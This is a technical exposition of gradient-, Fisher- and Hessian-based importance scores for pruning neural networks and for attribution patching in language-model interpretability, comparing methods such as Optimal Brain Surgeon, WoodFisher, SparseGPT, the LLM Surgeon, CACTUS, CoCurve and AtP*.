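With squared error, the exception unit scored higher than the rule unit, so pruning would have removed the rule unit. For a target $t$ and an output $o$, the slope of $(t-o)^2$ with respect to the output is $-2(t-o)$, which shrinks as the output approaches the target. An input with an error of 0.01 therefore contributes a tenth as much slope as an input with an error of 0.1. The network always learned the exception last, so that input still had the largest error when training stopped, and its contribution outweighed those of the other fifteen inputs.

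The absolute error $|t-o|$ has a slope of 1 or −1 at any distance from the target. Switching to it changed the ratio between the two estimates tenfold and ranked the units correctly. The estimates were still inaccurate, as the cue salience network showed, because backpropagation multiplies the error's slope by the slope of the output neuron's sigmoid, which is near zero at the sigmoid's flat end.

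### Signed, absolute and squared scores

In the network with the rule and the exception, the slopes shrank because the error on every input was shrinking. Slopes can also vanish only on average, when those of different examples cancel, which is why Molchanov and colleagues took absolute values in 2016. Squaring each example's value has a similar effect, but the rankings can differ. Suppose that removing each of three units would have these first-order effects on the loss, in a network that has not quite reached a minimum:

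| Unit | Effect on single examples | Signed average | Absolute average | Squared average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +0.1 on all | **0.10** | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Q | +0.3 on half, −0.3 on half | 0 | **0.30** | 0.09 |
| R | +5 on one in a hundred, 0 on the rest | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.25** |

Each score puts a different unit first. The signed average misses Q entirely, and squaring favours units such as R that matter a great deal on a few examples. But if the effects are normally distributed around zero, the absolute average is a fixed multiple of the square root of the squared average, so the two rankings are identical. This fits the results of *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning*, which compared squared slopes with the 2016 score on a network that predicts where people look in a picture. The two pruned equally well when there was no retraining and no penalty for computation.

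Squaring has to come before most of the averaging. If the slopes on single examples have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the squared average over a random batch of $B$ examples is, in expectation,

$$\mu^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{B}$$

At a minimum of the loss, $\mu$ is zero, which leaves $\sigma^2/B$. Scores from small batches therefore rank the units in the same order as scores from single examples, but they shrink towards zero as the batch grows. Because only the order matters, *Fishers for Free?* (2025) prunes with the running average of squared gradients that many optimisers already keep during training, so the scores need no extra computation. The results were slightly worse than with freshly computed squares and much better than with random pruning.

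*An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) averages the gradient over the whole dataset first. It drops the first-order term on the grounds that this average is about zero, then replaces the Hessian with the square of the same average. At an exact minimum, this "Hessian importance" would be zero for every unit, so it can rank units only because the network is not at one. The paper's first-order score uses the same averages but takes their absolute value instead of squaring them.

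Papers also disagree about whether to add the signed gradient to a curvature score. *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning* reports that adding it made pruning worse. Molchanov and colleagues found the opposite in their 2019 experiments on ResNet-18. They measured the effects of removing channels and compared them with the scores across all layers. The rank correlation was 0.901 for curvature alone and 0.957 for curvature plus gradient. The order of operations may explain the difference. The 2019 score adds the two terms on each batch and squares the sum before averaging over batches, so gradients that point in opposite directions don't cancel.

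### A second-order score in disguise

Squared gradients are also closely related to curvature. Suppose that the loss is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. This is the usual loss for classifiers and language models. Differentiating twice with respect to a weight $w$ gives

$$\frac{\partial^2(-\log q)}{\partial w^2} = \left(\frac{\partial \log q}{\partial w}\right)^2 - \frac1q\,\frac{\partial^2 q}{\partial w^2}$$

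The first term on the right is the squared gradient. To average the second term, suppose the answers occur with the probabilities the network predicts. Each answer then has weight $q$, which cancels the $1/q$ and leaves the sum of $\partial^2 q/\partial w^2$ over all answers. The probabilities add to 1, so this sum is the second derivative of a constant, which is zero. The average curvature $h$ therefore equals the average squared gradient, which is the weight's diagonal entry $F$ in the Fisher matrix.

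Now take the first-order score for a weight, $w$ times its gradient $g$, and average its square:

$$\overline{(g\,w)^2} = w^2\,\overline{g^2} = w^2 F \approx w^2 h = 2s$$

Here $s = \tfrac12 h w^2$ is the saliency from Optimal Brain Damage. The first two steps are exact for any network and any loss. Only replacing $F$ with $h$ requires the network to fit well. The factor of 2 doesn't change the order, so a squared first-order score ranks the weights the same way as a second-order one. For a gate, $w = 1$, so half the average squared slope estimates the rise in loss.

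For a gate, using the Fisher matrix only means squaring the slope, although *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) describes it as a way to add second-order information to first-order pruning. The factor $w^2$ matters more when scoring weights. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) leaves it out and sums squared gradients, so a weight near zero can score highly even though deleting it would change almost nothing.

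### When the network has memorised the answers

The Fisher matrix and the Hessian agree only if the data follow the probabilities the network predicts. Suppose a network predicts whether a coin will land heads, using evidence from a single unit. Without that unit, the network gives heads a probability of 50%. In one case, the coin lands heads 80% of the time, and the network has learned to predict 80%. In a second case, every toss in the training data was heads, and the network predicts 99%.

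| | Predicts 80%, sees 80% heads | Predicts 99%, sees only heads |
|---|---|---|
| True rise in loss without the unit | 0.193 | 0.683 |
| Signed first-order estimate | 0 | 0.046 |
| Half the average squared slope | 0.154 | 0.001 |
| Half the curvature | 0.154 | 0.105 |

With the 80% coin, the slopes for heads and tails cancel exactly, but their squares give the same estimate as the curvature, and it is fairly close to the true value. With the other coin, the unit matters more, yet the squared slope is about 99 times smaller than the curvature because the network is nearly right on every toss. The curvature is also too low, because it shrinks as the prediction approaches certainty.

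Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue that deep networks often resemble the second case. Many have enough parameters to fit their training data almost perfectly, so the gradient on each example is close to zero while the Hessian generally is not. Taking absolute values or squares doesn't help when the slopes are close to zero on every example. In the extreme case of the two-gate network, which fits its only example perfectly, the slopes are exactly zero but the curvature is 1/2.

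For the squared error $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, where $f$ is the network's output and $y$ the target, the gradient on one example is the remaining error $r = f-y$ times the gradient of the output. The average squared gradient therefore contains the factor $r^2$, which shrinks toward zero as the fit improves. Hassibi and Stork avoided this in Optimal Brain Surgeon by building their Hessian from the gradients of the output alone.

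High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the squared gradients are reliable either. Kunstner and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to artificial data, and the squared gradients matched the curvature only when the model's assumptions about the data were right. That model classified 73% of the examples correctly, while the models with wrong assumptions classified at least 85% correctly.

They recommend drawing an answer at random from the network's predictions and computing the gradient as if that answer were correct. Using one such answer per example takes no more computation than using the real labels. For the second coin, the draw would occasionally be tails, and the resulting large slopes would raise the average to the curvature, 0.105 in the table. *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning* derives its score this way in an appendix, without assuming that the network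 fits the data, but then uses the real labels instead, so the problem returns.

Language models are usually closer to the first coin, because most texts can continue in many ways. Before Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, its loss on Python code was about 1.3, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 27% for a typical correct token. At that loss, the gradients on single examples are far from zero.

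### A metric that training did not minimise

Attribution patching mostly avoids the problem because its metric is usually not the training loss. Training brings the average slope of the loss to zero, but nothing in training does the same to the slope of the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Changing nearly any weight that affects this difference could still raise or lower it, just as changing the gates in the two-gate network could still change its output.

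The equation that turns a gate's slope into weights times gradients assumes that the replacement is zero. When the replacement comes from a second prompt, the change in activation varies between prompts, and the average score need not vanish even if the metric is the training loss.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean run has this problem in full. Its slopes at the clean run are all zero, so Syed and colleagues had to avoid it. Conmy and colleagues had preferred the divergence because a search that maximises a task metric such as the logit difference can find a circuit that does the task better than the whole model, and such a circuit doesn't describe the model accurately. The divergence penalises changes in either direction. The first non-zero term in its expansion around the clean run is the second-order one, and its Hessian there is the Fisher matrix, so second derivatives are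 the natural tool for this metric. A first-order method can still use the divergence if it starts from the corrupted run, where the slopes are generally not zero.

The slope can also shrink because the model is confident. If the metric is the logarithm of a token's probability $p$, its slope with respect to that token's logit is $1-p$, which is 0.5 when $p$ is 50% and only 0.01 when $p$ is 99%. Every unit's score on that prompt shrinks by the same factor, so prompts where the model is confident contribute little to an average over many prompts. The logit difference has a slope of 1 with respect to the correct token's logit however confident the model is, which is part of the reason Nanda prefers it.

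Changing the metric doesn't help when the flat region is inside the model, as with a saturated attention weight. If the other attention scores stay fixed, the slope of an attention weight $p$ with respect to its own score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 but 0.0099 at 0.01 or 0.99. Nanda warns of the same problem in feed-forward neurons, whose activation function is almost flat for strongly negative inputs. Unlike a confident output, such a flat region can make one unit's attribution score misleadingly small without affecting the scores of other units. This is one of the failures that Kramár and colleagues set out to correct.

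## What second derivatives cost and how large models avoid the full Hessian

Curvature can show that a unit matters even where its slope is zero. The usual objection to second derivatives is that they take too much computation, because the work of computing a Hessian grows as $N^2$. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) give this reason in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* for scoring the features of a cross-layer transcoder with first derivatives instead. The strength of this objection depends on what $N$ counts.

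### Counting the entries

The Hessian for $N$ variables has $N^2$ entries, and inverting it, as Optimal Brain Surgeon requires, takes roughly $N^3$ operations. The table below compares Le Cun and colleagues' digit network with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 feed-forward neurons. *TriSP* lists the same counts for Mistral-7B, so they are typical of models this size. The times assume a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second.

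| Variables | $N$ | Entries in the Hessian | Time to invert it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 1 million | 1 microsecond |
| Weights of the digit network | 2,578 | 6.6 million | 17 microseconds |
| Neurons of Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 | $2 \times 10^{11}$ | 97 seconds |
| Weights of Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ | 16 million years |

At two bytes per entry, the Hessian over all the weights would take up 128 million terabytes. The Hessian over the heads is smaller than that of the 1989 network and takes up about two megabytes. The Hessian over the neurons takes up about 420 gigabytes, and storing each pair only once would halve that.

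In a large model, the full Hessian is too large to compute over weights, but it is manageable over heads, and for neurons it depends on the compute budget. Optimal Brain Surgeon needs the Hessian over weights, the largest of the three, because it adjusts the weights that survive pruning. To rank only heads, one can expand the metric in the heads' gates instead.

Computing the full Hessian takes time proportional to $N^2$ if the $N$ variables are weights, but only proportional to $N$ if they are gates on a model of fixed size. Each of the Hessian's $N$ columns takes about as long to compute as a few gradients. A gradient with respect to the weights takes time proportional to $N$, while a gradient with respect to the gates takes the same time however many gates there are.

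### Multiplying by a Hessian nobody has built

Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, starts from the fact that the Hessian describes how the gradient changes. If we move the variables $u$ a small distance $r$ in the direction $v$, the gradient $g$ becomes

$$g(u + rv) = g(u) + r\,Hv + \text{terms of order } r^2$$

Subtracting the two gradients and dividing by $r$ therefore approximately gives $Hv$, the Hessian times the vector $v$. This is awkward in practice because $r$ has to be small, so the computer subtracts two nearly identical numbers and loses most of their digits.

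Pearlmutter takes the limit exactly, by differentiating the gradient calculation itself. In current software the simplest way is to compute the gradient, multiply it by $v$, add up the products to get a single number, and backpropagate that number with $v$ held constant:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial u_i}\sum_j g_j v_j = \sum_j h_{ij}v_j = (Hv)_i$$

*Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) explains that this method only takes first derivatives of first derivatives, so it needs no formula for second derivatives. The result is exact, and the computer never stores the Hessian. In the two-gate network, both slopes are $-(1-a/2-b/2)$. With $v = (1, 0)$, the sum is the slope for $a$. Differentiating it with respect to $a$ and $b$ gives 1/2 and 1/2, the first column of the Hessian.

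In theory, a Hessian-vector product takes a small, fixed multiple of the time needed to compute a gradient. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, a site for machine-learning research articles, measured this multiple on an image network and two transformers. In the programming library JAX, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient. In PyTorch, which is more widely used, it took four to five times as long for the transformers. A gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so a product takes about as much as six to fifteen. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a figure of about twelve.

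The full Hessian over Llama's 1,024 heads would therefore take 1,024 Hessian-vector products, equivalent to between 6,000 and 15,000 forward passes on each batch of text. That is a lot of computation for a ranking, but the Hessian includes all the interactions between pairs of heads. Measuring these by removing heads two at a time would take 523,776 runs.

Often a few columns of the Hessian are enough. Chen and colleagues study transcoders that can have millions of features, so they say the full table of pairwise interactions is infeasible. But they need only a small part of it to find features that matter only in combination. They measure how each feature that narrowly missed selection interacts with eight features already selected, by running the model with both members of each pair. If all the borderline features shared the same eight partners, eight Hessian-vector products would give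 a second-order estimate of all these interactions.

Optimal Brain Surgeon needs the inverse Hessian, but Pearlmutter's method only multiplies the Hessian $H$ by a vector. To find $H^{-1}b$, one solves $Hx = b$ iteratively, using one such product at each step. The standard method, conjugate gradients, finishes in at most $N$ steps in exact arithmetic. Singh and Alistarh (2020) report in *WoodFisher* that it needs many steps on neural networks because the curvature varies so widely between directions.

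### What one product over all the units returns

A single first-order pass scores all the units at once, so one might hope that a single Hessian-vector product does the same for curvature. Let $\delta_i$ be the change that removes unit $i$, which is $-1$ for a gate, and let the vector $\delta$ contain these changes for all the units. One product gives $H\delta$. Multiplying its $i$-th entry by $\tfrac12\delta_i$ gives

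$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i\,(H\delta)_i = \tfrac12\,h_{ii}\,\delta_i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}h_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

The first term, the unit's own curvature term, is the second-order effect of removing that unit alone. The rest is half of its interaction with each of the other units. The scores of all the units sum to the second-order prediction for removing them all together, so each score is the unit's share of that total.

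In the two-gate network, $\delta = (-1,-1)$ and $H\delta = (-1,-1)$, so each unit scores $\tfrac12$, half the damage of 1 from removing both. Removing one unit alone raises the loss by only 1/4. Interactions can also give a score of 0 to a unit whose removal would raise the loss. If the second unit instead subtracts from the output and the target is 0, the loss is $(a/2-b/2)^2$. Removing either unit then raises the loss by 1/4, but removing both leaves it at 0. Both units score 0 because $H\delta = 0$.

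Activation patching changes one unit at a time and leaves the others in place, so a curvature correction to attribution patching needs only the unit's own second-derivative term, without its cross terms with other units. Computing that term exactly requires a separate Hessian-vector product for each unit, with $\delta$ set to zero for all the others. Each product takes as much computation as six to fifteen forward passes, whereas ablating the unit takes only one forward pass and gives the true effect, including higher-order terms.

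Random probing can avoid this by filling $v$ with random signs, $+1$ or $-1$, and averaging $v_i(Hv)_i$ over many draws. The unit's own term contributes $h_{ii}v_i^2 = h_{ii}$ every time, while each interaction contributes $h_{ij}v_iv_j$, which is positive as often as negative and averages to zero. In the two-gate network, equal signs give 1 and opposite signs give 0, so the average is 1/2, the correct curvature.

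Larger interactions require more probes, because the interactions are the noise in the estimate. If each of 1,024 heads has interactions one hundredth as large as its own curvature, ten probes estimate the curvature to within about 10%. This takes at most 150 forward passes, compared with 1,024 to ablate every head. If the interactions are a tenth as large, the same precision takes about a thousand probes, and ablation is much faster. *Estimating the Hessian by Back-propagating Curvature* (2012) proposes another estimator for the diagonal and for single entries, and reports very accurate results on neural networks with relatively little computation.

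Pearlmutter saw no reason to expect the diagonal to approximate the full Hessian well in general, and thought the approximation would probably get worse as networks grew. He also warned that inverting the diagonal doesn't give the diagonal of the inverse. In the two-gate network with a damping of 0.0001, one divided by a gate's curvature is about 2, but the corresponding diagonal entry of the inverse is about 5,000.

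### Optimal Brain Apoptosis

Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Brain Apoptosis*, use the combined score for pruning. They define the second-order importance of a parameter $\theta_i$ as

$$\sum_j h_{ij}\,\theta_i\,\theta_j$$

This is the expression above with each parameter's own value as the change and without the factor of ½, which doesn't affect the ranking. A unit's score is the sum over its weights. Sun and colleagues present their score as the change in loss that one parameter causes, but they calculate it as if all the other parameters went to zero too. Nobody prunes a whole network, so the score doesn't directly measure the effect of removing either one unit or the set chosen for pruning.

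Computing the Hessian's cross terms between layers starts with finding the pairs of layers that have them. These are pairs where one layer feeds the other, and pairs whose outputs the network multiplies together, as attention does. An extra forward pass then carries the effect of changing the earlier layers' parameters through the network.

They compared several scores with the measured effect of masking single neurons in ResNet32, an image network, on two collections of small photographs, one with 10 classes and one with 100. The table gives each score's average rank correlation with that effect within a layer.

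| Score | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Brain Apoptosis | 0.421 | 0.443 |
| First-order | 0.409 | 0.292 |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | 0.362 | 0.304 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.347 | 0.287 |
| Weight size | 0.289 | 0.271 |

The combined score came first both times, though its lead over the first-order score was tiny on the easier task, and none of the correlations is high. It predicted single removals surprisingly well, which may be because removing a neuron deletes many weights together, so the cross terms between those weights belong in the prediction. When Sun and colleagues ranked neurons across layers, the result depended on how they rescaled each layer's scores. With one rescaling, Optimal Brain Damage reached 0.541 on the harder task, higher than Optimal Brain Apoptosis reached with any.

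After pruning and retraining, the combined score clearly outperformed the first-order score on a vision transformer. At 1.3 times the original speed, ImageNet accuracy fell from 81.07% to 79.64% with the combined score and to 77.65% with the first-order score. The gap was smaller on ResNet50 at twice the original speed, where accuracy was 75.62% with the combined score and 75.26% with the first-order score.

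Scoring one batch took 6 times as long as an ordinary training step on ResNet32 and 16 times as long on the vision transformer. A full pruning run with 50 rounds of scoring took about 4.2 hours. Sun and colleagues' sum is $\theta_i(H\theta)_i$, so an ordinary Hessian-vector product with $v=\theta$ would also give it. The timings on ICLR Blogposts suggest this would take two to five times as long as computing a gradient, although those timings come from different networks and code.

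### Building the table from gradients

The Fisher matrix avoids differentiating twice. With $g^{(n)}$ as the gradient on example $n$, it is

$$F = \frac1m\sum_{n=1}^m g^{(n)}\,g^{(n)\mathsf T}$$

All $N^2$ entries of the approximate Hessian come from $m$ gradients, one per example, so one can store the gradients instead of the matrix. For 1,024 head gates and 1,000 examples, the gradients contain about a million numbers, all of which a first-order score already uses. Approximating the Hessian for heads, including all interactions, therefore needs almost no extra computation. The approximation is good only if the data follow the probabilities the network predicts.

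Even so, *A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers* begins by dropping everything but the diagonal, because of the difficulty of choosing units rather than the size of the matrix. With only the diagonal, the best units to remove are those with the lowest scores. If the off-diagonal entries are kept, the damage from removing a head depends on which others are gone, and 1,024 heads have $2^{1024}$ possible subsets.

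Singh and Alistarh developed WoodFisher to estimate the inverse Hessian that Optimal Brain Surgeon needs for networks with millions of weights. It updates the inverse one example at a time using Hassibi and Stork's formula, but with gradients of the loss instead of the network's output. With $m$ examples and $d$ weights, the time grows as $md^2$ instead of $d^3$. They found that 100 to 400 gradients are usually enough.

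For large networks $d^2$ is still too much, so they split the weights into blocks of $c$ and ignore the cross terms between blocks. The time then grows as $mcd$, in proportion to the number of weights. The full inverse for ResNet-50, an image network with 25.5 million weights, would have $6.5\times10^{14}$ entries, while blocks of 1,000 reduce this to $2.6\times10^{10}$. The blocks keep only the interactions between weights that happen to be close together in the same layer.

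Kunstner and colleagues warned that squared gradients vanish when a network fits its data well. Singh and Alistarh replied that individual gradients did not vanish in their experiments. They plotted parts of the Hessian and the Fisher matrix for a small image classifier. The two had similar patterns but different scales, and the difference in scale doesn't affect a ranking. This visual comparison on a small network doesn't settle the question for networks that have memorised their training data.

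The block structure made a large difference when Singh and Alistarh pruned without retraining. On ResNet-20, a smaller image network, WoodFisher kept about 5 percentage points more accuracy than deleting the smallest weights with 70% of the weights removed, and 10 points more at 80%. Using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix did worse than pruning by weight size once more than 30% of the weights were removed, even though they estimated the diagonal from 16,000 examples and used only 1,000 for WoodFisher. So in this network, second-order pruning was worth doing because of the cross terms and the adjustments to other weights that they allow.

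With retraining between steps, little of the advantage remained. ResNet-50 started at 77.01% accuracy on ImageNet:

| Weights removed | WoodFisher | Smallest weights first |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.73% | 76.60% |
| 90% | 75.26% | 75.09% |
| 95% | 72.16% | 71.65% |

Singh and Alistarh also tried a version called WoodTaylor, which puts the gradient term back into the expansion. In early tests on a partly trained network, pruning with WoodTaylor kept about 5% more accuracy than pruning by weight size.

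### A separate problem for each layer

For billions of weights even small blocks become a burden, and the most common solution is to replace the loss with an easier function. Take one layer of the model and run some text through it. Let $X$ be the table of its inputs, with a row for each token, and let $\delta$ be the change to the weights that lead into one output neuron. The neuron's outputs change by $X\delta$, and the total squared change is

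$$\lVert X\delta\rVert^2 = \delta^{\mathsf T}X^{\mathsf T}X\,\delta$$

Layer-wise methods minimise this function. Its Hessian, $2X^{\mathsf T}X$, depends only on the inputs, so it is the same for every output neuron in the layer and can be computed with forward passes alone. Weights into different output neurons don't interact, so the Hessian of the whole layer consists of copies of one block along the diagonal. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) uses this structure to approximate the Hessian of a recurrent layer, one that feeds its output back into itself. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the block has 17 million entries, and a single GPU can invert it easily.

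The layer-wise problem satisfies two of Le Cun and colleagues' assumptions. The squared change is zero before pruning, so the unpruned weights are at an exact minimum even if training had not converged. The function is also exactly quadratic, so even a large change to the weights causes no error from higher-order terms. All the inaccuracy comes from using this function in place of the network's loss.

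Optimal Brain Compression applies Optimal Brain Surgeon to this problem for both pruning and quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits. *CORP* (2026) describes it as a way to make second-order compression scale, but notes that such methods must still estimate or invert large curvature matrices.

SparseGPT adapts the approach to large language models. The main obstacle is that Optimal Brain Surgeon needs a new inverse after each deletion, so if every output neuron loses different weights in a different order, each needs its own series of inverses. As *ROSE* (2026) explains, SparseGPT works through the inputs in a fixed order from left to right and changes only the weights it has not reached yet. All the output neurons therefore have the same weight positions left to adjust and can share one inverse. A standard factorisation of that inverse, computed once at the start, contains everything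 needed for the pass. SparseGPT chooses which weights to delete one group of columns at a time. *ROSE* keeps this procedure but changes the order in which the weights are processed.

A layer-wise method tries to preserve all of a layer's output, including parts that later layers don't use. Suppose a layer has two output neurons, and later layers read only the first. The method counts an error of 1 in either neuron equally, though only an error in the first affects the loss. Makni, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2026), in *Two for the Price of One*, call such methods "gradient-blind". They are second-order methods, but they use the Hessian of the layer's output error, not of the model's loss, so a weight's score doesn't predict how much worse the model will get if that weight is removed.

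### Bringing the loss back with two small tables

*The LLM Surgeon* puts the later layers back into the calculation without a full Hessian for each layer. Let $x$ be a layer's input at one token and $a$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. The gradient for the weight from input $i$ to output $j$ is $x_i a_j$. An entry of the Fisher matrix is therefore an average of four factors, which the method splits into two averages:

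$$\overline{x_i\,x_k\,a_j\,a_l} \;\approx\; \overline{x_i\,x_k}\;\cdot\;\overline{a_j\,a_l}$$

This is the Kronecker approximation. It needs one table for pairs of inputs and another for pairs of output gradients. The inverse of the whole matrix also splits, so one only has to invert the two small tables. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the savings are enormous:

| What one stores | Numbers | Depends on the loss |
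|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian of the layer | $2.8\times10^{14}$ | yes |
| Blocks of 1,000 weights | $1.7\times10^{10}$ | yes |
| Two Kronecker tables | $3.4\times10^{7}$ | yes |
| Diagonal | $1.7\times10^{7}$ | yes |
| Inputs only (layer-wise) | $1.7\times10^{7}$ | no |

Splitting the average treats inputs and gradients as unrelated. Suppose a weight's input is 1 and its output gradient is 0 at one token, and the values are reversed at another. The weight's gradient is the product of the two, so it is zero at both tokens, and so is the weight's Fisher entry. The Kronecker approximation instead multiplies an average squared input of 1/2 by an average squared output gradient of 1/2 and gets 1/4, because it also counts the first token's input combined with the second token's gradient, which never occurs. When Singh and Alistarh pruned a small, fully connected network that reads handwritten digits,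 WoodFisher did better than the Kronecker approximation, even though that type of network suits the approximation best.

Minimising the resulting function under a limit on the number of weights is slow. Makni and colleagues wrote a faster solver, CACTUS, for the objective of *The LLM Surgeon*. It keeps two copies of a layer's weights, one free to minimise the predicted damage and one with the required number of zeros, and pulls them together over many rounds. Updating the free copy directly would take time proportional to the cube of the number of weights in the layer. CACTUS instead rotates the inputs and outputs into the directions in which the two tables become diagonal, so that each entry has its own equation, which a single division solves. It needs to compute the rotations only once per layer.

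They removed half of the weights of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, without retraining. The table gives its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. All the methods used examples from C4, a collection of web text, to choose which weights to remove, so the WikiText-2 test uses text less like those examples. ALPS is a layer-wise method with a solver similar to CACTUS's.

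| Method | Objective | C4 | WikiText-2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | | 19.85 | 13.66 | |
| SparseGPT | layer-wise | 24.43 | 18.04 | 24 min |
| ALPS | layer-wise | 22.60 | 16.40 | 43 min |
| *The LLM Surgeon* | Kronecker | 23.50 | 19.80 | 20 h 13 min |
| CACTUS | Kronecker | 21.85 | 16.27 | 42 min |

*The LLM Surgeon* ran on two GPUs, each more powerful than the single GPU used for the other methods, so the difference in computation is larger than the difference in running time. It used the gradients of the loss but did worse than ALPS on both texts and worse than SparseGPT on WikiText-2. How well a method solves its optimization problem can therefore matter more than whether that problem includes the loss. The fairest comparison of the two objectives is between ALPS and CACTUS, because their solvers are similar. In that comparison, using the gradients lowered perplexity by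 0.75 on C4 but by only 0.13 on WikiText-2.

CACTUS also outperformed SparseGPT on a larger model. Makni and colleagues pruned Qwen3.8-27B so that two of every four weights were zero, a pattern that current GPUs can speed up. Perplexity on C4 rose from 11.27 to 13.42 with CACTUS and to 14.17 with SparseGPT.

### From scattered weights to heads and neurons

SlimGPT extends the layer-wise version of Optimal Brain Surgeon to whole heads and feed-forward neurons, removing them in batches and adjusting the remaining weights. *TriSP* reports that SlimGPT needed only 7 gigabytes of GPU memory to remove 20% of LLaMA-7B. With half of it removed and no retraining, the model averaged 52.23% on a set of language tasks, more than the first-order method LLM-Pruner achieved with retraining.

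Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, write out the layer-wise Hessian for units directly. If neuron $i$ has activation $y_i$ and outgoing weights $w_i$, removing a set of neurons changes the layer's output by the sum of their contributions $y_iw_i$. Squaring this sum gives a table with the entries

$$Q_{ij} = (w_i^{\mathsf T}w_j)\;\overline{y_i\,y_j}$$

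Two neurons interact if their outgoing weights point in similar or opposite directions and their activations tend to occur together. Computing the table of these interactions requires no derivatives. In Llama-3.1-8B, the table would have $14{,}336^2$, or 206 million, entries per layer. All 32 layers together would have about 6.6 billion entries, one thirty-second as many as the Hessian over all the neurons, because the method leaves out interactions between layers. Xu and colleagues use gradients of the final objective only to decide how much to prune from each layer.

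Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CoCurve*, include interactions across the whole model, and replace the derivatives with ablations. Their metric is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unpruned model, whose slopes all start at zero, so they can drop the gradient term without assuming anything about training. Let $G_u$ be the rate at which the logits change as unit $u$ disappears. The exact Hessian of the divergence is then

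$$H_{uv} = \mathbb E\big[\,G_u^{\mathsf T}\,K\,G_v\,\big], \qquad K = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\mathsf T}$$

where $p$ lists the probabilities of the next token. Each entry combines two single-unit effects, so nobody has to remove a pair. Gong and colleagues substitute the measured change in the logits when they remove a unit completely for the derivative $G_u$. They divide Llama-3.1-8B into 768 units, which are attention heads and groups of feed-forward neurons. Running the model 768 times, each time without one unit, gives them estimates for all 294,528 pairs.

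The two-gate network shows why this works. Removing either unit lowers the output by 1/2, and the second derivative of the squared error with respect to the output is 2. The cross term is therefore $2\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac12$, the same as in the Hessian, although we never removed both units at the same time.

After CoCurve removed 30% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model had a perplexity of 21.6 on WikiText-2, compared with 26.6 for LLM-Pruner and 196.8 for SlimGPT. The unpruned model's perplexity was 6.4. SlimGPT's high perplexity comes from a test in which Gong and colleagues let no method change the remaining weights. The test therefore measures only the choice of units and excludes the weight adjustment that Hassibi and Stork designed Optimal Brain Surgeon to make.

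Even an exact Hessian of this divergence misses some interactions between heads. Suppose a backup head does nothing until another head fails. Removing the backup head from the intact model doesn't change the logits, so its $G_u$ is zero. By the formula, all its entries in the table are then zero too, including the one that pairs it with the head it backs up.

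## How far first-order scores miss the effect of a single unit

Patching a backup head alone changes nothing, so even an exact measurement misses it. First-order scores also miss units that an exact measurement would find. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of these additional misses in attribution patching (AtP) and built a corrected version, AtP*.

### Saturated attention

An attention head compares a query, computed at the position it writes to, with a key computed at each position it could read. Each comparison gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which add up to 1 and determine how much the head reads from each position. If only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid of its score.

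Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.99 on the right name in the clean prompt, and patching that name's key lowers the weight to 0.01. The attention score falls by 9.2, from 4.6 to −4.6. At the clean prompt, the slope of the weight with respect to the score is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so the first-order estimate is that the weight falls by 0.09, when it actually falls by 0.98. If the metric changes by 3 for every 1 of attention weight, the estimated effect is −0.27 and the true effect is −2.94.

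Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. For a patched query, they combine the corrupted query with the clean keys, compute the new attention weights, and multiply the change in those weights by the metric's gradient with respect to them. In the example, this gives −2.94. Applying the fix to all the queries and keys in a model takes less computation than two forward passes.

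In Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, attribution patching gave low ranks to many queries and keys with large measured effects on prompts that ask for the country of Barcelona or Beijing. Patching these queries and keys often changed an attention weight a great deal. Recomputing the softmax removed most of these misses.

The remedy for neurons is simpler. Kramár and colleagues score a neuron's output after the activation function instead of its input to that function. Real patching gives the same result either way, but scoring the output leaves one fewer nonlinear step for the gradient to approximate.

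### Effects that cancel

A unit can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers. Suppose patching a unit raises the metric by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 indirectly, so the total effect is 0.2. If the linear estimate gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the score is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true effect.

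The second fix, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, and each time blocks the gradient through that layer. In a model with 12 layers, suppose the indirect effect passes only through layer 8. Blocking layer 8 gives a score of 2.0, blocking the unit's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.02. GradDrop adds up the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one:

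$$\frac{2.0 + 10 \times 0.02}{11} = 0.2$$

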